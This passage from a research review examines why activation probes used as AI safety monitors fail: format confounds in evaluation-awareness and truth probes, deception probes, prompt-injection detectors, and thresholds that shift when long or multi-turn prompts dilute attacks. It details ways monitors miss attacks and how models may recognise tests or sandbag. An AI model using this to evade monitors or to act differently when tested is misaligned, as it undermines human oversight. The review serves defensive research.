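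With a system prompt, the model took on the character's identity in every test. The truth probe's scores for the character's false beliefs rose relative to those for other false statements but stayed on the false side. The team then fine-tuned the model to answer in character. On a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, the character's false beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, only 0.05 higher than before. When challenged, the fine-tuned model defended these beliefs just 14.2% of the time.

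Fine-tuning on harmful advice had a larger effect. Truth-probe scores for falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in the broader test. This suggests that the probe can detect deeper changes, and that ordinary role-play causes much less of this deeper change.

Sturgeon and colleagues also report one of the few direct tests of how the chat template affects a truth probe. They trained the probe on raw text, then used it on new statements placed in the template. Its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama, close to the ceiling of about 0.98 they give for a probe trained in the template, and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B. In both cases, the template shifted the scores but mostly preserved their order. At layers 24 to 30 of Llama, however, the transferred probe did no better than chance. Whether a truth direction remains usable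 in the template can therefore depend on the layer. Some of the study's results for prompted characters come from layer 30, so they deserve less weight.

### Role-play

Lampinen's team favors another explanation, that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. This accounts for the result from the argument and for the smaller effect of the stories. It also fits the finding that Gemma's own replies and another model's scripted replies had similar effects, because both present the assistant as the same kind of character.

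Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (*Persona Perspectives*, 2026) found that a one-sentence persona instruction can have a related effect. They trained truth probes on uncontroversial claims without a persona, then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as either a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. The probes mostly stayed accurate on ordinary facts, although the accuracy of one probe based on SAE features fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

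The scores for controversial claims changed with the persona. Without a persona, the probes classified as true most claims that liberals usually endorse. Under the conservative persona, the median probability of "true" for these claims fell well below 50% for all three kinds of probe. As in the chakras conversation, scores for general facts changed much less than scores for claims connected to the role.

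This seems to conflict with the small shifts that Sturgeon and colleagues found, possibly because the probes read different positions. Kozlowski and colleagues read the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues read the end of the statement. Kozlowski and colleagues also measured how political personas change the relations between concepts, and the differences were about half as large when they averaged over all tokens outside the system prompt. The role may therefore affect the coming answer more than the representation of the statement.

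The content may also matter. Llama probably learned clearly from its training data that there is no ether, but the same data contain plenty of support for both sides of many political disputes.

### A probe that measures something else

The probe may also have been measuring, all along, a property that usually goes with factuality rather than factuality itself. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that probes for correctness mainly track the probability the model assigns to each answer. They trained two sets of probes to identify correct answers, one on pairs in which the correct answer was likelier and the other on pairs in which the wrong answer was likelier. Only the first set did better than choosing by the model's probabilities. Probes trained to rank pairs of wrong answers by likelihood could also pick out correct answers to new questions.

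Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in steering. In a small base version of Gemma 3, a vector meant to favor correct answers instead favored whichever answer was already more likely, even when it was wrong. So a steering vector's effect can reverse even without a long conversation.

The evidence from chats is weaker. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether the first answers of Qwen2.5-7B were correct, then applied it unchanged after the user asked again. The probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions where the model kept a wrong answer. It also rose when the model switched to a correct answer that the user had supplied. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answers a model keeps, but the pattern did not hold up on new questions in four other models.

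A probe that only tracked likely answers would have failed on the opposite-day training data, where the model got only 11.8% of general questions right. The probe could instead have learned what the current character sincerely believes. On opposite day, the character knows the real answers and reverses them as a game. In the chakras conversation, it appears to mean what it says. After a story, the assistant has no reason to believe the plot. This would explain all three results, and combines the role-play account with the idea that the probe measures something other than factuality.

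One test of this would be whether the model also represents the facts separately during the conversation. Training a new probe only on the chakra questions would not be enough, because the model got all of them wrong and a probe could succeed by reading the model's intended answer and reversing it. The training data would need to include both questions the character answers correctly and questions it answers incorrectly.

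## Probes that learn the format instead of the concept

The truth probe that reversed after long conversations may have measured something that usually accompanies truth, such as what the current character believes. Similarly, a probe can measure a text's layout instead of the intended concept. If every positive training example has one layout and every negative example has another, a probe can reach almost 100% accuracy by distinguishing the layouts. Held-out examples from the same data will not reveal the problem, because they have the same two layouts. The probe fails only on text where layout and concept no longer go together. That failure may look like a change in how the model represents the concept, even though the probe never measured the concept.

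### Probes for whether a model is in a test

The clearest case is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that a prompt comes from a test rather than an ordinary user. A model with this ability could behave well in safety tests and worse elsewhere. Asking the model whether it is being tested may reveal that it is, so researchers have looked for the answer in its activations.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues trained linear probes for evaluation awareness on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). They built their preferred probe from yes/no questions about whether the model was being evaluated, pairing each question answered "Yes" with the same question answered "No". The probe's direction was the difference between the average activations at the two answers. To classify a new prompt, they averaged the probe's score over all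 the prompt's tokens.

This probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on a benchmark of test-like and deployment-like prompts. Classifying the prompts by length alone gave 0.584, and classifying them by number of special characters gave 0.598. The probe classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in four deception evaluations as test-like. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models may already recognize many such evaluations as artificial.

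The two examples in each training pair had the same layout, so layout didn't help predict the labels. The probe's direction could still respond to layout, and this would have raised its scores on the wider tests, where evaluation prompts came from benchmarks and deployment prompts came from real users. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts classified as tests were often more structured, and that the probe sometimes misclassified users' math questions as tests. They also chose which of 80 layers to probe by comparing scores on the same benchmark that gave the 0.816, so that figure is somewhat optimistic.

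### Crossing layout with purpose

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's purpose (evaluation or deployment) from its layout (benchmark or casual) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using four sets of prompts that covered every combination. Devbunova trained a standard probe on only the two sets usually contrasted, benchmark-style evaluation prompts and casual deployment prompts. A second probe, the paired probe, was trained on all four sets. Both probes read the last token of the prompt. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

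| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark layout | Tests of knowledge, science and math | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual layout | First lines of dialogues from a reasoning test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual layout | First messages from real chatbot conversations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark layout | Real first messages rewritten as test items | 94.5% | 7.2% |

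The standard probe followed the layout in every row. Its results were almost the same at the other layers reported, from 8 to 31.

Neither length nor formal language explains this. The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the users' messages only 113, so Devbunova sampled the messages to match the benchmark prompts' lengths, leaving 1,076 prompts in each training set. When another model rewrote the users' messages in an academic tone without changing their layout, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

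Some of the benchmark-style rewrites accidentally included an answer. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. This may be because an answer at the end of a prompt changes the token that the probe reads.

A small example shows why the standard probe ignores purpose even if the model represents it. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes layout (3 for benchmark, −3 for casual) and the second encodes purpose (1 for evaluation, −1 for deployment). The standard training set contains only evaluation prompts in a benchmark layout, at (3, 1), and casual deployment prompts, at (−3, −1). Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights then gives a probe proportional to w = (3, 1), which relies mostly on layout. This probe misclassifies a deployment prompt in a benchmark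 layout, at (3, −1), which scores 3·3 − 1·1 = 8, and a casual evaluation prompt, at (−3, 1), which scores −8. If the training set has equal numbers of all four kinds of prompt, layout no longer predicts the label, and training gives a probe proportional to (0, 1), which classifies every point correctly.

Paired training changes only the probe, so the information the retrained probe uses to separate the evaluation sets from the deployment sets was already in the activations when the standard probe failed. The same is true of the rotated truth direction in the toy example.

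### What the paired probe may have learned

It is less clear that this information concerns evaluation. The casual evaluation prompts are stand-ins made from the first lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset that tests how well models reason about conversations. An opening line on its own contains no task and little sign of a test. The standard probe is therefore arguably right to classify 0% of these lines as evaluation, and the paired probe's 100% is suspicious. The paired probe may have learned to recognize MuTual. The MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the standard probe's two training sets.

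This model's activations have 4,096 coordinates, and in a space that large a linear probe can usually separate four distinct clusters into any two groups. One check would be to train a probe on an arbitrary grouping, with benchmark-style evaluation and casual deployment in one group and the other two sets in the other. If it learned this grouping just as well, the paired probe's success would be weak evidence that the model represents purpose.

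Devbunova tested the paired probe on a random fifth of the same four datasets, so the test could not reveal this problem. The closest thing to an outside test used AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to evaluate safety. Both probes classified all 920 requests as deployment. Devbunova takes this as a warning against using the probes as general safety monitors. The result also suggests that the paired probe did not learn a broad concept of evaluation, although a bare harmful request could easily come from a real user.

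*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much familiar datasets can inflate a probe's score. Fomin trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets, many of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but it fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. A classifier using SAE features identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy.

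Datasets with only one label explain only part of the drop in accuracy. For five datasets that each contained both malicious and harmless prompts, holding out the dataset lowered accuracy by an average of 12.5 percentage points. Reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify datasets did not eliminate this drop. Those directions partly overlapped with the ones that identify malicious prompts, so removing them may also have removed some of the information needed to detect malicious prompts.

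The rewritten users' messages are labeled "deployment" because of where the text came from, but a person who saw a question with four lettered options would probably assume it was from a test. A model could reasonably classify it the same way. If so, a probe that labels the rewritten message as evaluation may be correctly detecting the model's own classification.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by building its probes from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair share a task and differ only in whether the framing suggests a test or real use. The purpose is then apparent from the prompt, but a probe could still learn the particular words used for the framing.

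### Models judge by layout too

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Devbunova's prompts to a wide range of open models and recorded the models' own judgments. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.644 at distinguishing transcripts of tests from those of real use, but only 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts. The AUROC for Gemma 2 9B's chat version fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Both models correctly classified over 90% of the benchmark-style evaluation prompts but almost none of the benchmark-style deployment prompts.

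The models therefore seem to use layout as evidence of a test, as a person might. This makes the standard probe's 94.5% harder to interpret, because the probe may detect either the layout itself or whether the model classifies the prompt as a test based on that layout. A probe that detects the model's classification would be useful for studying whether models recognize tests. The paired probe could be the wrong tool for that purpose, because it is meant to recover the prompt's true origin.

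Nayan and colleagues argue that Gemma 2 9B's internal representation is more robust than its stated judgments. They trained a logistic-regression probe on the model's activations for test-like and deployment-like questions, then added text to the questions, such as a statement that the AI was being tested. The model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. The additions were the same for both kinds of question, and the original questions remained in the prompt, so any difference in style between the two kinds would have remained too. The result therefore shows that the probe still works when text is added, but it doesn't show that the probe ignores format.

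Probes built by the method of Nguyen and colleagues reached AUROCs between 0.631 and 0.752 in ten Gemma models on the prompts that cross layout with purpose. These scores are from the best layer in each model, and the averages over layers were between 0.459 and 0.601. Some of the apparent success could be luck, because there were so many layers to choose from.

An exploratory analysis of SAE features in Gemma 3 1B shows one way a paired probe could succeed without a general concept of evaluation. One feature, which seems to respond to wording typical of benchmark statements, had an average activation of 12.3 on the real benchmark prompts, 1.7 on users' messages rewritten in the benchmark layout, and 0.04 on the casual evaluation prompts. A probe could use this feature to recognize real benchmarks and a different feature to recognize MuTual.

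Steering gave better evidence that the models use something like a direction for evaluation. When Nayan and colleagues added such a direction at three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model judged 83% of real conversations to be evaluations, up from 67%. Adding a random vector lowered the share to 58%. The direction can therefore influence the model's judgment, but the experiment does not show what activates it in ordinary use.

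They also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across models, including the models' judgments of transcripts, their judgments of Devbunova's prompts and the scores of internal probes. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures had a statistically significant correlation. A probe whose scores match one of these measures may therefore not match the others.

### When each label has its own dataset

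The same confusion can arise whenever researchers take the examples for each label from a different source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish problems that call for deduction, for generalizing from examples, and for finding the best explanation. Each kind of problem came from its own benchmark. The probe was 100% accurate at layer 32. A probe trained to identify the benchmark necessarily had the same accuracy, because the two labels always agreed.

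Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations whatever they could predict linearly from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance for three classes. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format. However, each kind of reasoning had its own benchmark in these data, so removing what the benchmark predicted also removed what the kind of reasoning predicted. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the original probe had relied only on reasoning. They acknowledge that this step may remove a genuine signal, and their data cannot show whether the probe relied on format or reasoning.

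Better negative examples can show whether a probe has learned the format instead of the concept. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They added banners with malicious instructions to screenshots of web pages and trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both text and images, to distinguish these from clean screenshots. They then tested the same probe, without retraining it, on whether it could distinguish the malicious banners from other banners in the same place, font and color.

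| Malicious banners compared with | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Clean screenshots | 0.998 |
| Banners without text | 0.990 |
| Banners with harmless instructions | 0.718 |
| Banners with scrambled text | 0.489 |

The probe ranked malicious instructions no higher than gibberish, so its nearly perfect first score is poor evidence that it recognized malicious content. It may have picked up some meaning, since it scored 0.718 against harmless instructions, but those came from only five templates. The scrambled text kept the attacks' punctuation and mix of capitals, which the probe may have recognized. Each comparison used only 20 attacks, so the 95% interval for the gibberish result is wide, from 0.327 to 0.647.

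In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) put 2,000 injected prompts per model and 1,000 harmless ones into the same template, with the same system message and field names. The AUROCs of five detection methods on two models ranged from 0.683 to 0.935. These scores are well below the near-perfect ones from looser comparisons, but the study does not compare the same detectors with and without matching, and Gupta and Tembey warn that comparing one detector's new scores with its older ones does not isolate the effect of matching. Their results show how well the detectors worked when injected and harmless prompts shared a template. Li and colleagues provide better evidence of how much a score can fall.

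### The choice of tokens to average

Format can also affect a probe through the choice of tokens it reads. In a September 2026 experiment, researchers trained deception probes for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on role-play dialogues. They then tested the probes on 912 multiple-choice responses, some honest and some from a model that was deliberately underperforming. They tested each response in its original form, with reasoning and markup tags, and again as a standard sentence giving the same answer. One probe used the average activation over the whole response, and another used the average over its last four tokens.

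| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, standard sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same change to the text raised one probe's AUROC by 0.207 and lowered the other's by 0.192. A researcher who had tried only one probe might have concluded that a uniform layout helps transfer, or that it hurts, depending on the probe. An average over a whole response includes the reasoning and tags before the answer, so removing them changes the average a good deal.

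The standard sentence removed the reasoning as well as the layout, so layout alone may not explain the changes. In earlier trials on two other models, removing just the tags made little difference. Knowing only which dataset a question came from was enough to predict its label with an AUROC of 0.946, far higher than any probe achieved.

Even when a probe reads only one token, the best token to read can depend on the data. In one of Fomin's comparisons, the probe's accuracy on HarmBench rose from 43% to 65% when it read the end of the assistant header instead of the last token of the user's message. On a set of email attacks, the same change lowered accuracy from 71% to 29%. The best layers can also depend on the model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, last-token probes worked best in the middle and later layers of five models, but in the sixth they worked only in the first few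 layers and were near chance after that.

The evaluation-awareness results of 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable, because Nguyen and colleagues averaged activations over the whole prompt while Devbunova read them at one token. Giving every text the same ending, as with the key phrase for truth probes, makes the position where the probe reads more uniform, but the probe can still learn the text's layout if the layout predicts the label.

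### Controls for format

The easiest control is to predict the labels from surface features before training a probe on activations. Li and colleagues did this for detecting malicious instructions hidden in text. Four numbers about each prompt gave an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for their probes. One of the numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version, which is unavailable in ordinary use. The perfect score still shows that a classifier could separate the two groups without using the prompts' wording. A low score would not rule out reliance on surface features, because the list tested may omit the one the probe uses.

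A stronger control uses matched negative examples, which should keep the layout and change only the concept. Researchers should score them with the original probe, because a retrained probe wouldn't show what the original had learned. Reporting each combination of layout and label separately also helps. If Devbunova had pooled four equally large sets, the standard probe's accuracy would have been about 51%, which looks like random guessing, even though the probe followed the layout almost perfectly.

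A probe trained on all the combinations gains nothing by using layout, but the test should still include a dataset left out of training entirely. Ideally, this dataset would contain both labels, because a probe can score 100% on a single label by always giving the same answer. Researchers should also choose the layer and tokens before seeing the test results, or at least report how the results change with other choices.

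A truth probe meant to work on both raw text and chat should be trained on true and false statements in both formats, so that the template cannot predict the label. It would then be useful to test the probe on a third format, such as a play script, because a probe that works on both training formats may have learned a separate cue for each.

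## Monitors checked on one format and used on another

Even a probe that has learned the right concept needs a threshold before developers can use it as a monitor. Developers usually set this threshold on the kind of text they tested the probe on. When people then use the model in another format, the probe's scores can shift, and the monitor can get much worse without anyone noticing.

### Fewer alarms, more misses

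Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless and harmful conversations are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful conversations score 3 points higher on average. The threshold is set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations. Then every score drops by 1 in a new format.

| | Original format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC within the format | 0.98 | 0.98 |
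| False alarms per million harmless conversations | 10,000 | about 440 |
| Harmful conversations caught | 75% | 37% |

This is the offset from the toy example, and it does not show up in the AUROC. If 100 in every million conversations are harmful, the share of alarms that are real rises from 0.7% to almost 8%, so the people who review the alarms would see an improvement. But the monitor would miss 63 of the 100 harmful conversations, up from 25.

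If every score rose by 1 instead, the monitor would raise over 90,000 false alarms per million conversations, and its operators would soon notice and adjust it. They are therefore more likely to discover a shift that causes false alarms than one that makes the monitor miss harmful conversations.

### Long prompts and several turns

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report a more extreme version of this problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 3,175 training prompts were nearly all short, and the thresholds also came from short prompts. The team then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, which they made by adding public code to a request. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor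 that reads the text itself.

| Monitor | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Attacks missed, short | Attacks missed, long | Attacks missed, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
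| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The first two probes raised fewer false alarms on long prompts than on short ones, but missed most of the long attacks. Dilution can explain this without any change in how the model represents an attack. Suppose the tokens of a 500-token attack score 4 on average and all other tokens score −1. The average is 1.5 in a 1,000-token prompt and about −0.997 in a 900,000-token prompt, compared with −1 in a prompt with no attack. A new threshold would not help much, because average scores would ordinarily differ between codebases by far more than 0.003. The attention probe uses a weighted average, with weights it learns from the activations, but it apparently still gave the attack too little weight.

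Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would set it off 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. As a compromise, the team's preferred probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a single odd token matters less.

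A summary score can hide such failures. Kramár and colleagues combined all their error rates into one weighted score that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The plain attention probe scored 3.53%, slightly better than the smaller model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at 3.71%, even though the probe missed 88% of the long attacks and Flash-Lite missed 55%.

Every probe in the table still missed at least a fifth of the attacks spread over several turns. The training set had only 41 attacks of this kind. Flash missed fewer, but it also flagged 20% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the probe with short windows. These percentages fit a set of only 61 conversations, so the difference is about five conversations. The attacks begin with innocent questions and gradually become malicious, which may matter more than the turn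 markers. Testing the same messages in a single prompt would show how much the turns themselves contribute.

Google has since put probes informed by this work into its public Gemini products.

### Synthetic training text and real conversations

Some probes carry over to quite different text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognize situations where a mistake could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote all the training text, varying the tone, length, language and style of the requests. The researchers also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily.

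They tested the probes on chatbot conversations, medical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, posts about mental health, and transcripts with tool calls. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about as high as medium-sized language models that read the text. GPT-4o also labeled the test data, so the probes may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes, but manual checks mostly matched its labels.

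At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best text-reading model caught 55%. This is about what one should expect, since an AUROC of 0.91 would correspond to catching 33% if the scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes. The probe's scores were also poorly calibrated on the new data, so the researchers looked for uncertain cases near the median score instead of near 0.5.

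Averaging over all tokens worked well here, while reading only the last token consistently worked poorly. But these texts had at most 4,000 tokens. A developer who chose averaging because of this result and then used it on million-token prompts could get a monitor like the linear probe that missed 99% of long attacks.

Other detectors have transferred badly even between collections of short prompts. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious inputs were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from their training datasets but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The researchers conclude that the probes had learned superficial patterns. They may be right, but a constant offset in the probes' scores can cause a large drop in accuracy by itself. McKenzie and colleagues mainly reported AUROC, which such an offset doesn't change, so the two results may conflict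 less than they seem.

### Deception probes trained on instructed lies

A monitor for deception has to find lies that nobody asked the model to tell, and researchers have few labeled examples of those. So in 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors at Apollo Research trained probes on simpler material. For one probe, they placed the same factual statements after instructions to be honest and after instructions to be dishonest. For another, they used short role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth. They tested the probes on scenarios such as insider trading, where the model deceives without being told to. McKenzie and colleagues cite the work as evidence that probes can detect deception reliably across varied datasets.

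Later tests were less favorable. Von Klinski and colleagues note that Liars' Bench, a 2026 benchmark, showed that these probes can fail to generalize. They also rebuilt both probes and tested them on characters with false beliefs. Each cell in the table gives two AUROCs. The first measures how well the probe separates the ordinary assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones, with each answer under its original prompt. The second uses the same answers but puts them all under the character's prompt.

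| Training data | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862, 0.438 | 0.947, 0.613 | 0.915, 0.607 |
| Role-plays with a reason to lie | 0.941, 0.819 | 0.872, 0.751 | 0.940, 0.838 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906, 0.901 | 0.885, 0.934 | 0.905, 0.955 |
| Facts, plus questions with instructions to answer incorrectly | 0.980, 0.976 | 0.945, 0.900 | 0.964, 0.988 |

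The probe trained on instructed pairs did well only when the prompts differed. In its training data, the instruction always revealed the label, so the probe could predict the label without learning anything about the answer itself. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave created the data for the third row, in which true and false replies follow the same prompt. The probe trained on that data was stable in all three models. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the last row themselves.

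*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses separate training prompts for 16 types of deception, from white lies to forgery, and 34 more pairs of prompts that vary the instruction's wording. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), that work showed that models can represent different types of deception differently, although some overlap heavily.

### Training on text the model did not write

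Researchers train nearly all these probes partly on off-policy text, which the model did not generate, so they can produce as many false statements as they like. But a model may process its own lies differently from falsehoods written for it, and those falsehoods are often replies it would be unlikely to give.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row of the table on prewritten text, and it had AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.980 on answers the models had written themselves. Off-policy training therefore does not prevent transfer, at least for simple factual answers.

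They also tested the effect of off-policy text in the test data. When they moved the characters' false answers under the ordinary assistant's prompt, where Llama would not normally give them, the average AUROC of ten probes hardly changed (0.778 before and 0.798 after). Under the character's prompt, where the true answers were off-policy instead, the average was 0.676. So off-policy text does not by itself explain the failures.

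The test under the assistant's prompt is easy, though, because the true answers there are also the likely ones. Even with the original prompts, the true answer was more probable than the false one in 83% of pairs. A probe that mostly measured how likely an answer is could therefore do well in both settings and fail once a character's prompt made the false answer more likely.

None of this affects monitors that read only users' requests, such as the Gemini probes, because the monitored model writes none of that text.

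### Agents that call tools

An agent's transcript alternates between the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied a Qwen2.5-7B agent that had just received a tool result with malicious instructions hidden in it. A probe used the model's activations before its next step to predict whether the agent would follow those instructions. The agent attempted each task up to ten times.

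One probe averaged activations over the whole request and ranked individual attempts well (AUROC 0.922). Gao set its threshold on separate tasks so that at most 5% of tasks would have even one harmless attempt flagged. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the malicious instructions at least once.

The high AUROC and the zero are compatible because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold has to allow for the highest-scoring harmless attempt at each task. If every harmless attempt had a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent attempts would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a monitor that checks every turn of a long chat. Gao points out that ten attempts per task is a stress test, so these rates do not describe an agent that tries each task once.

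The thresholds did not transfer well either, although both sets of tasks came from the same benchmark. The threshold for Gao's main probe, which read only the last token, was meant to allow false alarms on 10% of tasks, but the probe raised them on 14 of 75 (18.7%). If the two sets of tasks had been alike, this many false alarms would have occurred only 0.17% of the time. A threshold can be wrong even when the format stays the same.

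In a second test, with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 independent harmless examples for setting a threshold. This was too few to guarantee even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao rightly does not count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

Probes have done better at detecting agents' honest mistakes. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes on middle layers detected kinds of tool-calling errors that were absent from their training data. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a probe tested on new transcripts from the same source as its training data flagged about three quarters of the cases where a model failed to call a tool it needed.

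### Broader training data

Training on the new format can work well. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data reduced its misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The probe with short windows missed 3.0% of these attacks without training on any long prompts, so a better way of combining tokens achieved most of the benefit at much lower cost.

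A few labeled examples may be enough for a smaller change. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes by adding as few as 32 examples of the kind of text they wanted to monitor. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best text-reading model. The synthetic data still helped with 256 real examples.

Moving the training text into the chat template is less reliable. In Llama 3.3 70B, the truth probe that von Klinski and colleagues trained in the template reached an AUROC of 0.899, but it also read from a different token position. Changing only the position, by reading bare statements at an end-of-turn marker, gave 0.900, so the position accounts for the whole improvement on this test. In Gemma 3 27B, the probe trained in the template did worse than the one trained on bare text (0.735 compared with 0.840).

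### A threshold for each format

Resetting the threshold takes much less work than retraining. In the example at the start, lowering the threshold by 1 in the new format restores both the 1% false-alarm rate and the 75% detection rate. Developers need only harmless examples to do this, and almost all ordinary traffic is harmless.

They do need enough of them. The simplest rule is to take the highest score among n harmless conversations as the threshold. The chance that none of the n falls within the top share α of all harmless scores is (1 − α)ⁿ. To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate stays below α, this chance must be at most 5%:

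n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

Gao calculates that a limit of 5% requires 59 independent conversations. By the same formula, 1% requires 299 and 0.1% requires 2,995. Each format needs its own set, and several turns from one conversation do not count as independent. With only the minimum number of conversations, the threshold is usually stricter than necessary, so more examples would let the monitor catch more.

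A single threshold for mixed traffic can hide the problem. If half the harmless traffic in the example came from each format, a shared threshold could keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%. The monitor would then catch 82% of harmful conversations in the old format but only 47% in the new one.

However, a new threshold corrects only an offset in the scores. It cannot restore a signal that averaging has diluted or fix a probe whose scores have reversed, as the factuality scores did in some long conversations.

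### A second detector that reads the text

Running a language model over every conversation is expensive. Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which read the text of requests and replies, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A cascade reduces this cost by sending only some conversations to the text-reading detector. Kramár and colleagues passed a probe's 8% most uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error rate than with either detector alone, although the error bars were wide.

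A cascade works best when the two detectors make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that the errors of a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and a text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers. In Gao's tests on high-stakes requests, with thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms, a text detector caught 38%, a probe 50%, and the two combined 64%. But adding the probe to a text detector did not help on the agent tasks.

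Sometimes the text reveals very little about what an agent will do next. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested whether monitors could predict that an agent's next tool call would leak a secret. Two monitors that read the agent's private reasoning had AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.36, well below the probe's.

A cascade also offers some protection against a shifted threshold. Suppose the monitor in the example forwards every conversation that scores above 1. In the original format, it forwards 98% of the harmful conversations and 16% of the harmless ones. After the shift, it still forwards 84% of the harmful ones, whereas the probe alone would catch 37%. But a cascade that forwards only uncertain cases never rechecks conversations the probe scores as clearly harmless, which could easily include a heavily diluted attack.

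### Checks on real traffic

Developers already use real conversations to check for false alarms. The first Constitutional Classifiers increased refusals by 0.38% on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai. In the later comparison of probes and text classifiers, researchers set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues trained on traffic from one Google product and tested on traffic from another, which checks transfer better than training and testing on the same product.

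But the shifted monitor in the example would pass a check for false alarms alone, and would even score better than the original. Developers should therefore treat an alarm rate far below the expected one as a possible fault. This is easy to check because it requires no labels.

Measuring misses requires harmful examples in the new format, and a random sample of traffic will rarely provide enough. If 100 conversations per million are harmful, someone who reviews 10,000 should expect to find one. Kramár and colleagues instead inserted known attacks at the start, near the end and at the very end of long prompts. This let them find that the attention probe missed 88% of the attacks, although it raised no false alarms on long prompts.
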